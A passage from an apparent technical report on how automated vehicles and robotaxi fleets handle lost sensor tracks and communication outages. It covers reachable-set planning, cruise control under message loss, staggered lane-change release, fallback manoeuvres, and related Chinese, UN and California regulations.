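Roadside equipment could cover part of this gap. In ETSI's early design, vehicles negotiated directly with each other. Correa, Alms and colleagues proposed in *Infrastructure Support for Cooperative Maneuvers in Connected and Automated Driving* that roadside equipment support the manoeuvres too. A roadside unit with its own cameras could object to a manoeuvre on behalf of a vehicle that was unconnected or whose radio had failed. The unit would need a working communication channel, and a fault in it could mislead every car that relied on it.

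### What robotaxi fleets share

Public accounts of the outages in San Francisco and Wuhan describe links between the cars and their operators' remote staff and cloud servers. They do not make clear whether the cars also share positions, detected objects or planned lane changes with each other.

Information about power cuts or closed roads can stay useful for minutes or hours, so an operator can send it through a central server. A car's claim to a gap in traffic has to reach other cars within a fraction of a second. If these claims also went through the server, a lost connection could stop the cars from coordinating as well as from reaching remote staff. Direct radio messages between cars would avoid depending on the server, but a fault in the radios or their software could still affect the whole fleet.

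An operator could introduce gap claims within its own fleet using a private message format. Cars from rival operators would need a common format and the same tie-break rule, and each company would have to trust claims from the other's cars. Coordination is therefore easier within one fleet. It may also matter more there, because cars running the same software are more likely to move toward the same lane at the same time.

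## Treating a missing vehicle as still there

Sharing intentions by radio helps the twelve cars only while messages get through, but a car can also protect itself without help from the others. When a nearby vehicle drops out, the car's planner keeps it in the plan as a reachable set, which is the region of all the positions the vehicle could occupy by a given time, given limits on its speed, braking and acceleration. The region grows with time, and the planner keeps the car out of this region until sensors show that the space is empty.

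Treating a missing vehicle as still there would keep the twelve cars out of the middle lane when it holds traffic. But it would also make them wait when the lane is empty, and they might all move into it when the wait ends.

### How the region grows

Suppose a vehicle was travelling at speed *v* when the sensors lost it, can brake at up to *b* and can accelerate at up to *a*. After *t* seconds, the distance *x* that it has travelled along its lane lies between two limits:

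$$vt - \tfrac{1}{2}bt^2 \;\le\; x \;\le\; vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$$

The lower limit stays fixed after *v*/*b* seconds, when the vehicle would have stopped. The upper limit applies until the vehicle reaches its top speed. The table uses a vehicle last seen at 30 m/s (108 km/h) that can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 3 m/s².

| Seconds since last seen | Shortest distance | Longest distance | Length of the region |
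|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 m | 15.4 m | 1.4 m |
| 1 | 26 m | 31.5 m | 5.5 m |
| 2 | 44 m | 66 m | 22 m |
| 3 | 54 m | 103.5 m | 49.5 m |
| 4 | 56 m (stopped) | 144 m | 88 m |

The planner must add the vehicle's own length and any error in the last measurement. Even so, a tracker that deletes a vehicle after half a second discards a lot of information, because the vehicle's possible positions then span less than a metre and a half (first row).

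### When the region blocks a lane change

In the twelve-car scene, all the vehicles drive at 25 m/s. Relative to a car that keeps this speed, the back of a lost vehicle's region moves backwards by 4*t*² metres and the front moves forwards by 1.5*t*² metres. A car that moved into the middle lane would start with 21.5 metres free in each direction. The region of the vehicle ahead would reach it after 2.3 seconds, and the region of the vehicle behind after 3.8 seconds. A 3-second lane change begun at the moment of the dropout would be unfinished at 2.3 seconds, with the car mostly in the middle lane, so the planner should reject it.

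Until the sensors recover, waiting makes the conflict worse. The gaps between the middle-lane vehicles were 48 metres, and neighbouring regions close a gap of that size in about 3 seconds, leaving no free space between the first lost vehicle and the last.

A vehicle lost much further ahead doesn't have to block the lane change. At worst, it brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 39 metres. A car that completes the change in 3 seconds covers 75 metres and needs another 104 to stop at a gentle 3 m/s². The car therefore has room to stop only if the lost vehicle was at least 140 metres ahead.

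These figures are based on the assumption that the lost vehicle stays in its lane. If it could change lanes, its region would soon spread into the lanes on either side, and the twelve cars would have to treat their own lanes as possibly occupied. Planners need some assumptions about normal driving to prevent this. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) describes a method by Koschi and Althoff that uses the road layout and traffic rules to limit where a hidden vehicle could be.

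### What should release the space

The planner can update the region in each cycle by letting it grow and then removing whatever the sensors have just observed to be empty:

$$H_{\text{new}} = \text{Reach}(H_{\text{old}}) \setminus F$$

Here *H* is the set of possible positions, Reach adds every position the vehicle could have reached since the last cycle, and *F* is the space observed to be free. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) calculates the growth on a grid. For each cell that might hold a hidden vehicle, it finds every cell the vehicle could reach in one time step, then repeats the calculation from those cells. Rounding up to whole cells makes the region slightly too large, which is safer than making it too small.

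Different kinds of evidence justify different changes to the region:

| Evidence | What the planner can do |
|---|---|
| The sensors detect the vehicle again | Replace the region with the new track |
| The sensors observe part of the region to be empty | Remove that part and let the rest grow |
| The vehicle sends a fresh message from elsewhere | Remove the region |
| Another car reports part of the region as in view and empty | Remove that part, unless the two cars could share a fault |
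| Nothing detects the vehicle for several seconds | Keep the region and let it grow |

The last row is the main difference from an ordinary tracker, which deletes a vehicle after enough misses.

Evidence that a space is empty should come directly from sensor measurements, such as laser light that reaches the road surface or an object beyond the space. If the planner relied on the list of detected objects instead, the software fault that dropped a vehicle from the list could also make the planner treat its space as empty. For instance, a faulty update that ignored slow vehicles would leave them off the list, but the laser would still hit them and the grid would show their cells as occupied. In heavy spray, the laser might reach neither a vehicle nor the road, so the cells would stay unknown.

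Partial views also help if the planner remembers them. After 2 seconds, the region for the vehicle in the first table runs from 44 to 66 metres. Suppose the sensors then see that the first 16 metres of it are empty, which leaves 60 to 66 metres. The vehicle's speed at that point could be anything from 14 to 36 m/s, so one second later it is between 70 and 103.5 metres along. Without the partial view, the region would start at 54 metres instead of 70.

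### Planning around hidden areas

Most research on such regions concerns vehicles the car has never detected, such as one hidden behind a building at an intersection. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) calls these possible road users phantom agents and divides them into phantom vehicles and phantom pedestrians.

A dropout is easier to plan for than a hidden vehicle in one respect, because the planner has the vehicle's last position and speed. If a hidden vehicle could be travelling at anything from 0 to 36 m/s at the edge of the hidden area, its region is 37.5 metres long after one second, compared with 5.5 metres for the vehicle in the first table.

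*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) tested a planner that treats hidden space as possibly containing vehicles at a range of positions and speeds. In three simulated intersection scenarios, where fixed and moving objects blocked the view, the planner prevented every collision and kept a reasonable speed through traffic. Three scenarios are enough to show that the method can work, but not how often it would delay a car in ordinary traffic. None of them involved a lane change after a dropout. To narrow down where a vehicle could be, the paper suggests tracking the hidden areas over time, much like the partial view above.

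*I Know You Can't See Me* (2021) contrasts this approach with planners that estimate the probability that a hidden vehicle is present. A planner that uses reachable sets can guarantee safety if its assumptions hold, but it may drive so cautiously that it disrupts traffic. Using probabilities lets a planner keep moving at a small risk, without that guarantee. The two kinds of planner could act differently in the twelve-car scene. In the earlier example where some misses came from a lasting outage, the probability that the vehicle was still there settled at 0.16. A planner that accepted any probability below 0.2 would take the lane, while one that used reachable sets would wait.

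A car can also move to get a better view, which researchers call active perception. In the twelve-car scene, a car could drop back a few metres to see past an obstruction. Edging sideways would be a poor choice, because the other eleven cars' planners might classify it as the start of a lane change.

### Cruise control that loses its messages

Cooperative adaptive cruise control has a smaller version of this problem. Each car follows closely behind another, which reports its acceleration by radio. Without these messages, the following car has to infer braking from changes in distance and speed, which takes longer. Ploeg and colleagues, in a paper cited by *Stochastic String Stability of Vehicle Platoons via Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2019), describe an approach they call graceful degradation, in which the car continues with its own sensors and a wider gap.

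*Impact of Communication Loss on MPC based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) simulated strings of 5 to 25 vehicles in which 0 to 60 per cent of messages failed at random. Vehicles that kept a constant time gap coped better than those that kept a constant distance, especially in long strings. A longer time gap made the string more stable, meaning that a change of speed at the front faded as it passed backwards, but fewer vehicles could use the road. The simulations covered only random losses, so they don't show what happens when every message stops at once.

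Widening the time gap between cars can cut a lane's capacity by about half. For example, a lane of 5-metre cars driving at 90 km/h with 2 metres of standstill distance carries about 4,100 cars an hour with a time gap of 0.6 seconds, but only about 2,000 with a gap of 1.5 seconds.

Widening the gaps together also affects the traffic behind. Each car in that example needs another 22.5 metres, so in a string of six, the second car drops back by 22.5 metres, the third by 45 and the last by 112.5. To do this within 20 seconds, the last car has to drive about 20 km/h slower than the first, or about 7 km/h slower if they take a minute. The cars need extra space soon after the messages stop, so they can't take too long, but they could widen the gaps quickly at first and then more slowly.

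### What the caution costs

Needless waiting causes little delay when the lane change is voluntary. A car that stays at 90 km/h for 10 seconds instead of driving at 120 km/h falls 83 metres behind, a delay of 2.5 seconds. The wait matters more when a car must change lanes to reach an exit, because the car gets 250 metres closer to the exit in those 10 seconds.

This assumption restricts the car more when the lost vehicle was ahead in the same lane. Suppose it was 48 metres ahead and both were travelling at 90 km/h. At worst, the lost vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 39 metres, which leaves the car 87 metres in which to stop. The car can brake at 3.6 m/s² immediately, or continue for one second in case the sensors recover and then brake at 5 m/s² if they don't.

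The second option is a simple form of contingency planning, in which the planner prepares different continuations and delays the choice between them. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) combines this with reachable sets that the software learns during the drive, to make the car less cautious. Narrower limits can change the decision. If the planner assumed that the middle-lane vehicles would brake at no more than 3 m/s², the region of the vehicle ahead would take 3.8 seconds to reach the car instead of 2.3, so a 3-second lane change would pass this check. However, a limit learned while a vehicle was in view may not hold after the vehicle disappears, for example if it then reaches a queue and brakes hard.

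### Holding back and restarting together

If all twelve planners keep the lost vehicles in their plans, their decisions are still correlated, but they all stay in their lanes. This leaves the middle lane unused even if it is free, but it doesn't create a conflict.

Braking together is more dangerous. Suppose the outage also removes the vehicles ahead in the outer lanes, and all twelve cars brake at 3.6 m/s². They stay the same distance apart because they all slow down equally. But a human driver 25 metres behind the last car, with a reaction time of 1.4 seconds, has to brake at 4.1 m/s² to avoid hitting it.

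The surge could also happen later. When a shared outage ends, all twelve cars may detect that the middle lane is empty within the same fraction of a second. Each planner then has the same incentive to change lanes as before, now with no hidden vehicle in the way. The caution has prevented collisions with middle-lane traffic, but the twelve cars still compete for the same lane.

One remedy is a staggered release, in which each car waits a random time after the region clears and then checks the lane again. This varies when a car moves, while randomised lane choice varies whether it moves at all. The table again assumes that a car needs 0.8 seconds to detect another car's sideways movement.

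| Longest possible wait | Cars moving before the others can react | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 s |
| 2 seconds | about 6 | 1 s |
| 10 seconds | about 2 | 5 s |
| 30 seconds | about 1.3 | 15 s |

Ten seconds is enough to remove most of the surge, with little downside. Checking the lane again matters as much as the wait, because four cars may have filled it by the time the fifth is due to move. The cars would then nearly be taking turns, which is how they settled in the congestion game. A car could skip the wait if its sensors had detected no other automated cars nearby, provided it could tell which cars were automated.

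### Stopping in the lane or pulling over

When a car can't continue, the simplest minimal risk manoeuvre is to stop in its lane, as about a hundred robotaxis reportedly did in Wuhan. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* calls stopping a weak guarantee, because other vehicles may not be able to avoid the stopped car.

Pulling over takes the car out of traffic, but it may require the lane change that the dropout made unsafe. On a motorway with its hard shoulder on the right, the six cars in the right lane can reach it directly. The six in the left lane would have to cross the middle lane, where the lost vehicles may still be. They should stay in their lane, slow down gently and cross only after checking with their sensors that the space is clear.

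A single fallback for every failure is therefore a poor design. A better one would depend on what the car has lost:

| What has failed | What still works | Suitable fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The link to the operator | The car's own sensors | Drive on to a safe place and pull over |
| Radio messages from nearby vehicles | The car's own sensors | Stay in the lane and widen the gap |
| Sensing on one side | Sensing ahead | Stay in the lane until the side is clear |
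| Sensing ahead | Braking, within the space last observed to be free | Slow down and stop, in the lane if necessary |

If the explanation published in July 2026 is right, the Wuhan cars were in the first row but behaved as if they were in the last. Cars that have lost only their link could also start their fallbacks at different times. If each of a hundred cars kept driving for a random time of up to five minutes before looking for a place to stop, one would start looking every 3 seconds on average.

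### China's mandatory standard

China's first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, covers lost connections. Its drafters completed the draft for approval on 16 June 2026. According to 凤凰网, that draft required the driving system to respond reasonably when communication is unstable or remote help fails, without leaving the problem to remote staff. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with help from language models, the authorities issued the standard on 30 July, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

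TechNode confirms that the final text covers remote assistance but doesn't describe what happened to the June clause. The standard sets out what triggers a minimal risk manoeuvre and how the car must carry it out, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). The standard applies to Level 3 cars, which need a driver ready to take over, and Level 4 cars, which drive without one in set areas. Baidu's automated driving business, which runs the Wuhan robotaxis, helped draft the standard, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

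An earlier draft, from February, favoured pulling over. If the driver of a Level 3 car ignored a request to take over, the car could move out of the way of traffic and stop, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026).

Shanghai has added local rules for driverless test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October 2026. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the rules require a minimal-risk response, and staff must be sent to an immobilised vehicle within 15 minutes. They also require one remote safety officer per vehicle, or one for every three with approval. A company can easily meet these limits when one car fails. If a hundred failed together, it would need to send staff to a hundred places within 15 minutes, and at the lower staffing level each remote officer could have three stranded cars.

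### The UN regulation

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe has prepared a regulation on automated driving systems, provisionally numbered 185. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on 30 July 2026. They adopt it automatically after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it could enter into force at the end of January 2027.

In session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), one of the drafting group's chairs described the regulation as relying less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use and its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe. Under this approach, an authority could ask a manufacturer how its fleet would behave in an outage, but these reports mention no specific test for it.

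Some of the relevant wording was still changing in 2026. One amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in an annex with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". Another proposal, listed there under 27 April, would address remote support in a second version of the regulation.

### California's reporting rules

Of these three sets of rules, only California's explicitly mention several vehicles failing together, at least in the published accounts, and only as a reporting requirement. Since April 2026, companies have had to report each immobilisation, which is when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and needs a person to retrieve it or drive it, on site or remotely. The report must state whether several of the same manufacturer's vehicles were immobilised at the same time, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department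 of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A company applying to deploy driverless cars must also submit a summary of its immobilisations from the previous 12 months, under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

This would help investigators find an event like the one in Wuhan, but it would miss several of the failures in the twelve-car scene. If twelve cars stopped together and then restarted by themselves, none would count as immobilised. Companies must also report hard braking during testing, but only above 5 m/s², so those reports would not include twelve cars braking together at 3.6 m/s² or changing lanes at once without a crash.

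Manufacturers must describe how their cars reach a minimal risk condition, and how a car comes to a controlled stop if it can't reach one. The State Assembly's overview of the rules mentions no general ban on stopping in a lane. If a fleet causes problems, the California DMV can limit its size, locations and speed, or the weather in which it operates, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A smaller fleet puts fewer cars on the same stretch of road, but doesn't change how they respond to a shared failure.

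One California rule could make many cars change course at once. When emergency officials declare an area off limits, the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it, as the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains. The order must go out within two minutes, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. If sixty cars received it in the same second, those on one road could all start for the same exit lane. The manufacturer could instead spread the messages over the two minutes, redirecting one car every 2 seconds, starting with those closest to the emergency.
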